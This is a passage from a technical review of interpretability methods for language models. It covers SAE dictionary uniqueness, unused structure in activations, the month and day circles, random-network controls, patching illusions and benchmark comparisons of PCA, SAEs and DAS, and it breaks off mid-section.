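In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a unique dictionary may exist even though SAEs vary. They postulate that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of M feature directions, with non-negative coefficients. They also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, which ensures that two different sets of K features never produce the same activation. The three directions at 120 degrees satisfy this requirement for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because all three together cancel.

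Their uniqueness theorem also needs varied data. Every set of K features has to occur together, with strengths that vary enough to rule out simpler descriptions. If so, any other dictionary that meets the same cancellation requirement and reproduces all the activations exactly has to be less economical:

1. No other dictionary can use fewer than K directions per activation, whatever its size.
2. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them for some activations.
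3. A dictionary with the same M and K is the same dictionary, apart from the order of its directions.

The blue and red shapes from Apollo Research's example show why the data must be varied. A dictionary with a latent for each of the four kinds of object uses only one latent per object, instead of one for colour and one for shape. The theorem would rule out such a dictionary, but it doesn't apply here because no object is both blue and red, and colour and shape always have the same strength. Real text may have similar gaps, since some features never occur together and others always do.

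A real SAE also has errors and usually too few latents, so Peng and colleagues proved a second result, the recovery principle. If an SAE has *m* latents, the correct sparsity, and an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the total frequency of all features beyond the *m* most common. The result assumes that any two features sometimes occur without each other.

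The guarantee is weak because it covers few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number covered grows with the square root of the number of latents, *m*. With 10,000 latents, the guarantee covers on the order of 100 features, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs found the most common features first, which fits the principle. But the principle assumes near-optimal error, and these SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained, although they had enough latents for every feature and an ideal SAE could have made almost no error. Ordinary training can therefore fail to find a correct dictionary even when one exists.

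Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. More common latents were more likely to reappear. The larger SAEs had a similar number of broad latents but a much larger number of rare ones.

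The second is that SAEs trained on different data share latents for features common in both. Across pairs of datasets, such as one with Wikipedia and one without, between 26 and 59% of the SAE directions matched. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%, which suggests that similar data alone don't explain the overlap. But PCA is a weak baseline here, because a small change in the data can rotate components a long way when their variances are nearly equal.

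The third is that large enough SAEs recover both general and specific features, so general latents that disappear through splitting should return. In the SAE with 512 latents, a latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of the tested words starting with "ab". This share fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and rose back to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest one, so much of the splitting may have been caused by an L0 that was too low.

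These results are good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely. They are also compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, since a large dictionary can contain a stable set of common latents and many rare ones that vary. But the theory doesn't predict how many latents should match. Overlaps of 26% and 59% both count as confirmation, and it isn't clear how low an overlap would count against the theory.

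Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on residual streams. Their experiments used embeddings, which are a model's final output. No later layer uses an embedding, so these experiments can't show whether a network computes with the features. Even a proof that a residual stream had only one efficient dictionary wouldn't show this, because two networks can use identical activations differently.

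## Structure in the activations that the model does not use

In January 2025, Apollo Research made a general argument from the fact that two networks can use identical activations differently. The argument applies to neurons, principal components and SAE latents.

### The argument

The argument relies on the distinction between features of the activations, which give the shortest description of a layer's recorded vectors, and features of the model, which give the simplest causal graph of the whole network. Each feature is a node in this graph, and an edge connects two features if the earlier one helps to compute the later one. The simplest graph has few edges and separates circuits with different functions into different modules.

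The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A layer's activations contain structure that the network does not use.
2. The network's computation has structure that does not show in the activations of a single layer.
3. A method that sees only one layer's activations therefore cannot tell which structure the network uses.

The post illustrates the first premise with a network whose two inputs always lie on a complicated curve. For instance, the network might compute u + 2v from inputs u and v, where v = sin(5u) throughout the data. The shortest description of the activations uses the curve, because u alone then determines both inputs, but the simplest causal graph omits it, because the network would compute u + 2v for any other pair of inputs too.

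Real text contains far more regularities than a finite network can learn to use, and activations are transformed inputs, so some unused regularities should remain in them. Fully describing the activations could then be harder than fully describing the network. The components would also depend on which text a researcher records activations from. Apollo Research reports that SAE features depend strongly on the dataset used to train the SAE, even though the network stays the same.

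The conclusion follows if "cannot tell" means that there is no guarantee. But single-layer methods might still usually give right answers, because trained networks might mostly use the directions that give a short description. A commenter on the post described a range of possibilities. At one end, methods that assume sparsity, for example, find most of the network's features, and researchers need information from other layers only for the exceptions. At the other, every decomposition of a single layer is misleading. The post's examples describe networks that could exist, so they don't show where real networks fall in this range. One author agreed that "it is not a knockdown argument" and pointed out that the title says only that the approach may be doomed.

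### A network that squares its input

The second premise is easier to check, because a very small network satisfies it. Apollo Research describes an MLP with ten hidden neurons and one output, trained to compute x². The output is a weighted sum of the neurons, so it depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of hidden activations. Apollo Research predicted that PCA or an SAE would probably not find that direction.

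Four neurons are enough to work through an example by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), h₄ = ReLU(−x − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄

| x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The output is exactly x² at these five inputs. It depends only on the component of the hidden activations along (1, 1, 2, 2), so any change at right angles to this direction leaves the output the same.

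To run PCA on the five activations, we first compute their average, (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The variance of h₁ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Since h₁ and h₂ are never active together, their covariance is 0 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36. The other entries follow in the same way:

C = [[0.64, −0.36, 0.28, −0.12], [−0.36, 0.64, −0.12, 0.28], [0.28, −0.12, 0.16, −0.04], [−0.12, 0.28, −0.04, 0.16]]

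Replacing x with −x swaps h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, which leaves C unchanged. The eigenvectors therefore have the form (a, −a, b, −b) or (a, a, b, b). For the first form, Cv = λv reduces to two equations:

a + 0.4b = λa

0.4a + 0.2b = λb

These give λ² − 1.2λ + 0.04 = 0, so λ is 1.166 or 0.034. The second form gives λ² − 0.4λ + 0.008 = 0, so λ is 0.379 or 0.021. The four eigenvalues add up to 1.6.

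| Component | Direction | Share of variance | Cosine with the direction the network reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.65, −0.65, 0.27, −0.27) | 73% | 0 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.60, 0.37, 0.37) | 24% | 0.85 |
| 3 | (0.27, −0.27, −0.65, 0.65) | 2% | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.37, −0.37, 0.60, 0.60) | 1% | 0.53 |

As x goes from −2 to 2, the coefficient of the first component goes from −1.58 to 1.58 and always has the same sign as x. The activations mainly represent whether x is positive or negative, as someone who labelled the components would conclude, but the network does not use this information to compute its output. If we keep only the first component and the average, we preserve 73% of the variance but get an output of 2 for every input. The sign is a by-product of the ReLU, which requires the network to use separate neurons for positive and negative inputs.

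The second component is close to the direction the network reads, but it isn't the same. If we keep only this component and the average, the outputs for x = 0, 1 and 2 are −0.34, 1.28 and 3.89 instead of 0, 1 and 4.

All four neurons affect the output, and each has a simple, exact description, such as "x, if positive" or "the amount by which x exceeds 1". But these descriptions don't show that the network discards the sign of x. To see that, we have to look at the output weights, which are the same for each neuron and its mirror image.

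The sparsest code is even further from x². A dictionary with one latent for each nonzero activation reconstructs all five inputs exactly, with at most one latent active at a time. Its directions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) rescaled to length 1, and their mirror images. It also has the lowest possible L1 penalty, because the coefficients of length-1 directions cannot add up to less than the length of the activation. An SAE's encoder can compute this code. For example, one latent can compute h₁ − 2h₃, which is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The labels would be "x is 1", "x is 2", "x is −1" and "x is −2". No latent has a cosine similarity above 0.57 with the direction the network reads.

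A commenter on the post tried PCA on a trained version of the network. The second component was again fairly close to x², and the commenter did not find this especially helpful for interpreting the network.

Researchers can test components by intervening on them. In this example, intervention works well for ruling components out, since removing the first component changes nothing, but it works less well for confirming them. The second component accounts for 98% of the variance in the output, so it would easily pass an ablation test, and so would all four neurons. When one commenter suggested that steering or removing a feature was a more or less sufficient test, another asked how this would distinguish a true feature from a direction that has a high cosine similarity with it.

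### Many circuits in the same neurons

One could object that the squaring network has only one output, so its output weights show which direction matters. Apollo Research anticipates this objection with a larger example. An MLP layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions like x², each of a different input that is rarely active. Each function needs 10 neurons, so the average neuron helps compute 20 functions. The layer writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions.

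Each function produces activity in a ten-dimensional subspace, but the network may use only one direction in it. Without overlap, the 80,000 subspaces would need 800,000 dimensions, 20 times as many as the layer has. The output weights are no longer enough to identify the directions the network uses. They show that at least 30,000 of the layer's 40,000 dimensions have no effect on the residual stream, but the 80,000 results lie along overlapping directions in the remaining 10,000, and the weight matrix does not specify those directions separately.

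The mistake would also be hard to notice. A direction that the network doesn't use can still lie mostly within one function's subspace, so the passages that activate it most would all involve the same subject, and its label would look reasonable. The main sign of the mistake would be a large number of complicated connections from the components to the next layer.

This example assumes that MLP neurons compute many functions in superposition. Linsefors doubts this, and it fits poorly with Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons have one main function. But unused directions can arise without superposition. Whenever a network needs ten neurons to compute one number, nine of the ten dimensions are unused.

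### Circuits that read one layer in different ways

Even if a researcher knew every direction that later layers read, they might not be able to combine those directions into one dictionary. Suppose a model has a direction for each of 50 food attributes, such as sourness and price, and represents each of 1,000 foods as a fixed combination of these attributes. In 50 dimensions, the 1,000 combinations can be nearly orthogonal, with typical cosine similarities of about 0.14 (1/√50). One circuit could then read along the lemon direction to recall facts about lemons, while another reads along the sourness direction to predict the word "sour".

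Food directions and attribute directions are both features of the model, but they can't both appear in the sum x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … with the values that the circuits use. The activation for a lemon equals the lemon direction and also the sum of the directions for a lemon's attributes, so including both would give twice the activation. If the dictionary contains only foods, the sourness circuit needs connections to as many as 1,000 of them. If it contains only attributes, every circuit for facts about a food needs up to 50 connections. Including both sets at half strength reconstructs the activation correctly, but every circuit then has connections to both sets.

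One objection is that the attributes are the real features, because a lemon is only a combination of them. A model that had to represent a lemon with unusual attributes, such as a sweet one, might need a separate "lemon" direction, and an ordinary dictionary could then contain both that direction and the attribute directions. Researchers don't yet know how often features in trained models share a subspace in this way. If this is common, the formula behind all three methods is too restrictive, however well researchers choose the directions.

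### Computing with encrypted numbers

In their paper for neuroscientists, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of computation that doesn't show in the activations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a simple example, we encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted numbers and taking the remainder again gives 17, which is the encrypted form of 2 × 4 = 8.

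Fully homomorphic encryption allows any combination of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. A network that computed this way would have all the information it needed in its activations, but its neurons, principal components and SAE latents would reveal almost nothing about that information. Someone who could read the weights would learn more, because the weights would have to specify which operations to apply to the encrypted numbers.

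Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute with features without representing them in a readable form. It is poor evidence about trained networks, however, because it is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical limits may push both brains and neural networks toward simpler representations.

### Circles that come from the text

These examples show what could happen. To find out whether real activations contain structure from the data that the model doesn't use, researchers have studied the circles that months and days of the week form in language models' activations.

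Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from word counts alone. Their starting point is that simple word-vector models learn, to a good approximation, the leading eigenvectors of a table with an entry for every pair of words i and j:

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. The entries for the months depend mainly on the interval between the months, so the eigenvectors are waves, as in phantom oscillations. The slowest sine and cosine together place the months on a circle.

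Deleting the co-occurrences of months with each other changes at most 144 entries of the table, so the entries for other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", can still produce the circle. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but words without a season, such as the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", were not.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the analysis with 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The positions their theory predicted for the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the vectors computed from the counts, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, it predicted how the vectors for the 24 major and minor chords are arranged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Just 131,000 tokens from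 four astronomy books were enough to place stars and other objects roughly in their positions on the celestial sphere, though the cosine similarity was only 0.55.

Word vectors like these have no later layers, so nothing in the model uses the circle or the sphere. This is strong evidence that data can produce such shapes even when no computation uses them. Language models may still use such shapes, and intervention experiments suggest that some do use the circles.

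### What models do with the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

All three models have the circles, but GPT-2 does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 therefore doesn't use its circles successfully for this task, though it may use them for something else.

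In the other two models, Engels and colleagues located the circle in the activations at the day or month token. They moved the activation to a different day or month's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the layer's entire activation from a prompt about that day or month. This intervention usually worked better than copying the top five principal components. In Mistral, they also tried positions all over the circle's plane and found that the answer depended on the angle.

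This is good evidence that the circle carries the information the model uses to identify the day or month, but weaker evidence of how the model does the arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. Small networks trained only on such problems instead move around the circle by the required number of steps.

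To show this, they copied part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the sum from the months question, sometimes with 100 added, and it never answered with a month. Months questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model answered 3 in one case and 15 in the other.

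The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and the same circles appeared in questions about days, hours and ordinary sums. Ablating just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

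The two studies are compatible because moving a point around the circle changes which month the model starts from, and this changes the answer whether the model then rotates or adds. Llama may also be a real example of a model whose circuits read the same information in different ways, since it places August on the circle of months and also uses it as the number 8. But the addition result comes from one model and one type of question.

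Lampinen and colleagues give two more reasons for caution about interventions. Researchers can intervene only on candidate features they have already found, usually with methods such as PCA or regression, so features those methods miss never get tested. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer, which makes one mechanism look like the only one.

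### The space between the days

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between two days may also mean something, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether the model uses it.

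In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", early and late times shifted the model's activation at the day token toward the neighbouring days, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle formed by the days.

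They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation along the circle. Moving it halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along a direction outside the plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The time of day does affect the activation's position on the circle, but the model seems to use other directions to predict the hour.

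Gupta and colleagues found no other way in which the model uses the gaps between days. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation mostly moved from one of the days toward the centre of the circle, not around the circle toward the other day. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift left seven separate clusters.

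Early in the network, small changes also had less effect near each of the seven days than between them. When the researchers steered the layer 2 activation around the circle at a steady speed, the output changed in steps. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change, which may explain why an earlier study that steered there concluded that the representation was continuous.

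Steering the predicted hour gives the most direct evidence. The step pattern is weaker evidence, partly because some of it comes from the scores the model gives each day's name as the next word. Days are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour could behave differently. Still, the days are a clear case where a curve fits the activations well but the model appears to use only seven points on it.

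### Interpretable latents in random networks

If the data alone can put readable structure into activations, an SAE should find interpretable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the activations. In other versions, they kept the trained token vectors or used the model's weights from before training. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random.

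A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from every SAE. A judge model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and assessed whether the marks fitted the description. For the largest Pythia model, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

The researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. The descriptions then did hardly better than chance. This helps to explain the main result, because a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a single word, and such a latent is easy to describe.

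Random layers can also preserve sparse structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients but new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs in experiments on artificial data and word vectors that random MLPs also make activations sparser, but they leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

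Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. SAEs therefore find something in trained models that random ones lack, although the usual interpretability score barely reflects it.

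Other comparisons have shown a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap for small models. In chess-playing transformers, SAEs also recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because many meaningful things in text, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input.

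Comments on the Apollo Research post propose a wider set of such controls. For a classifier, researchers can shuffle the labels, train a second classifier on them, and check how much worse it does. For an SAE, they can use random sequences of tokens, or random weights that match each trained matrix's eigenvalues as well as its overall size. If a method does equally well on the control, its success is little evidence of what the model learned.

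Such a control can help with the squaring network. With random input weights and no biases, positive and negative inputs still activate different neurons, so the first principal component would normally follow the sign of x there too. A researcher who saw this would have reason not to treat the sign as something the network had learned to represent. But a component that appears without training can still be one that the trained network uses. The second component would also have a counterpart in the random network, one that follows the size of x, and the trained network does use something close to it.

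## Tests of whether the components match the model's computation

To test whether a trained network uses a direction v (of length 1), researchers often patch it. While the model processes prompt B, they replace the activation's coefficient along v with its value from prompt A:

x_patched = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

Suppose A is about the Eiffel Tower, B is about the Colosseum, and the patch changes the answer from Rome to Paris. This does not establish that the model represents a landmark's location along v, because a patch can change the answer through a direction that the model normally ignores. Removing a component that the model does use can also have little effect, so a small effect does not show that the component is unused.

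### How a patch can use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a patch can succeed along the wrong direction. In a simple example, an activation has two entries. The first differs between the two prompts, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is zero on both prompts. Makelov et al. call the first entry's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

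Let the activations on prompts A and B be x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (−1, 0), and let the output equal the second entry. If we patch the whole activation from A into B, or either entry alone, the output stays at 0. Suppose we instead patch along v = (0.71, 0.71), which is halfway between the directions of the two entries. The coefficients of A and B along v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v = (1, 1) to x_B. This gives (0, 1), which changes the output to 1. Neither entry both differs between the prompts and affects the output, but patching along v changes the output because v combines the two entries.

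Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP layers, where at least three quarters of the hidden activation dimensions are typically disconnected. They tested this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for a direction using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the output as intended.

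DAS found a direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues measured how far patching moved the model's preference. Patching this direction scored 46.7%, while patching the entire layer scored −8%, a small change the wrong way. Earlier work on how GPT-2 solves this task had also found that the layer contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS itself, because it also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and that direction passed further tests of its role.

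*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the inventors of DAS, argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same algebra. In our example, patching along (0.71, −0.71) changes the output to −1, so one could say that the layer contains two real mechanisms that cancel out, and that the patch reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a pair.

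*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens. It proves that if we split an activation into parts at right angles to one another and patch each part separately, the changes in the output add up to the change from patching everything at once. The sum is exact if later layers respond linearly, and approximate for small changes. In our example, the effects are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation changes the output in the opposite direction.

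Such excess effects are common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess comes from the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead rewarded DAS for matching the effect of replacing the whole input, its effect at the end of the network fell close to the effect of that replacement in fourteen models.

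A simple check is to patch the whole activation as well as the part, and to be suspicious if the part has a larger effect. Passing this check doesn't prove that the model uses the part, because several directions can have the right effect. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that researchers then have no principled way to tell which direction, if any, is the true cause.

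### What to do with the autoencoder's error

When researchers edit an SAE latent, the SAE's reconstruction error can also distort the result. Suppose one entry of an activation is 5. Two active latents contribute 3 and 1, and the remaining 1 is the SAE's error. We want to know what happens when we remove the latent that contributes 1.

| Comparison | Before | After | Change at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
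| Original activation with edited reconstruction | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reconstruction with edited reconstruction | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Original activation with edited reconstruction plus error | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The first comparison is misleading because half of the change is the SAE's error. The other two isolate the latent's contribution, and researchers use both. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) computes the error x − x̂ before editing a latent and adds it back afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does the same to measure how an edit affects the model's accuracy, but compares two reconstructions to study the direction of a latent's effect.

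These two methods can still give different results in later layers. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(x − 4). If we keep the error, removing the latent changes the output from 1 to 0. If we compare reconstructions instead, the output is 0 with or without the latent, because the reconstructed x never exceeds 4. Keeping the error tests the latent's effect in the original model, though the error may contain some of the same feature.

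Researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents can treat the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate component. If the error matters a lot to a circuit, that is a sign that the SAE has missed the relevant features, as agarriga explains in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

### A direct comparison of the methods

*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), provides the most direct comparison of neuron-like coordinates, principal components and SAE latents. It tests whether a method can isolate a variable that the model might use to solve a task. For example, a model that adds numbers the way children learn at school would have a variable for whether to carry a one. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry and gives 42, while adding 30 + 47 requires no carry. If we copy only the carry variable from the second problem into the first, the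 answer should become 32. A method passes if copying the components it identifies for that variable makes the model answer 32.

Mueller and colleagues test standard coordinates (which they call neurons), principal components and SAE latents by copying selected components from one layer. They train a mask on examples to select the components that produce the expected answers as often as possible. DAS needs no mask because it learns its directions for the variable in question. All four methods therefore use labelled examples, but only DAS uses them to construct the directions. Mueller and colleagues also tried copying the entire activation.

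Some of the benchmark's tasks are multiple-choice questions, either about the colour of an object named in the prompt or about school science (the ARC dataset). The model might first find the position of the correct option and then look up its letter. To separate these two variables, the second prompt can have a different correct position and different letters. If we copy the position from the second prompt, the model should give the letter at that position in the original prompt. If we copy the letter instead, the model should give the second prompt's letter.

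RAVEL, another task, uses questions about the continent, country or language of a city. Half of the questions are about an attribute that the edit should not change, so a method that changed nothing would score about 50%.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | Whole activation | Standard coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | DAS |
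|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour question: position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Colour question: answer | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Science question: position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Science question: answer | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| City's continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
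| City's country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| City's language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Carrying a one | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

DAS had the highest average for every variable. Standard coordinates came second for all but one, and SAE latents never beat them. The results for Gemma 2 2B were similar, with a few small exceptions, such as SAE latents being one point ahead of the coordinates for a city's continent at the best layer. The carry variable was at chance in Gemma and only faintly detectable in Llama, perhaps because neither model has such a variable. Principal components did particularly badly on the colour questions, probably because they were computed from only about 100 examples.

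Mueller and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used the outputs of four attention heads and measured the squared error in the predicted preference between the names. For the position of the repeated name, the errors were similar, at 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for coordinates and 2.24 for principal components. For its identity, DAS had a clearer lead, with an error of 2.08, compared with 2.35 for coordinates and 2.33 for principal components.

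A mask can select many coordinates at once, and together they can contain a variable that none of them represents alone, so the strong result for standard coordinates doesn't show that each coordinate is meaningful. Since the axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, a randomly rotated set of axes might have done as well, but the benchmark did not include one. The result still counts against SAEs, because if a dictionary had a latent for a city's country, that latent should have been easy to find with a mask.

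Hoang and colleagues used a similar masking method to isolate Gemma 2 2B's representation of which country a city is in, using three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. The masks selected 2,828 latents from a TopK SAE, 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 from a ReLU SAE. Even when a set of thousands of latents isolates the country, it is hardly a simple description of how the model represents it.

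DAS optimizes its directions for the same measure that the benchmark reports, so its lead is less informative than it looks. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. Tests in which the answer should stay the same, as in RAVEL, detect directions with unwanted side effects. They don't rule out a direction that changes only the intended answer but does so through a dormant pathway.

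### Curved components and local regions

An open competition on the same benchmark tested more flexible versions of DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that one team added a nonlinear function to DAS. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70, for its continent from 75 to 84 and for its language from 63 to 72. It did not help with the carry variable, where the score fell from 54 to 53.

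The team's other method also included a small neural network during training, and its scores were similar. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the method can learn to compute the variable itself. Ordinary DAS can only rotate the activation, so it is less able to do this.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) improved on the unsupervised methods by giving up a single global dictionary. It divides the space of activations into regions, each with its own centre μ and a few directions of variation, the columns of a matrix W:

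x ≈ μ + Wz

Here z contains the activation's coordinates within its region. For instance, one region in Llama contains text about films and other fiction, and its directions separate detective stories from fantasy. The statistical model, called a mixture of factor analyzers, works like running a separate PCA in each region, but it also fits the regions themselves.

The table compares scores at the best layer for a city's attributes. For the colour questions, it gives the score for the position of the answer.

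| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Local regions | Coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B: position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
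| Llama 3.1 8B: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The local method beat SAEs in all eight comparisons, PCA in seven and standard coordinates in five. Part of its advantage over SAEs may come from its training data. Shafran and colleagues fitted it to the benchmark's own training examples, but used existing, general-purpose SAEs for comparison.

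When the mask could select only the centres of the regions in Gemma, the scores for cities hardly changed, but the score for the position of an answer fell from 80 to 39. A city's continent therefore seems to depend on which region the activation is in, and the position of an answer on where the activation lies within its region. There is no simple way to represent this difference with a global list of directions.

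### The same latent in different contexts

The benchmark tests whether a set of components can produce one specified change. Hoang and colleagues studied what a single latent does across many contexts. They used SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, removed one active latent at a time, and recorded the change in the model's logits, which are its scores for each possible next token. Each removal gives a vector with one entry per token. If a latent always pushed the output the same way, its vectors would all point in a similar direction.

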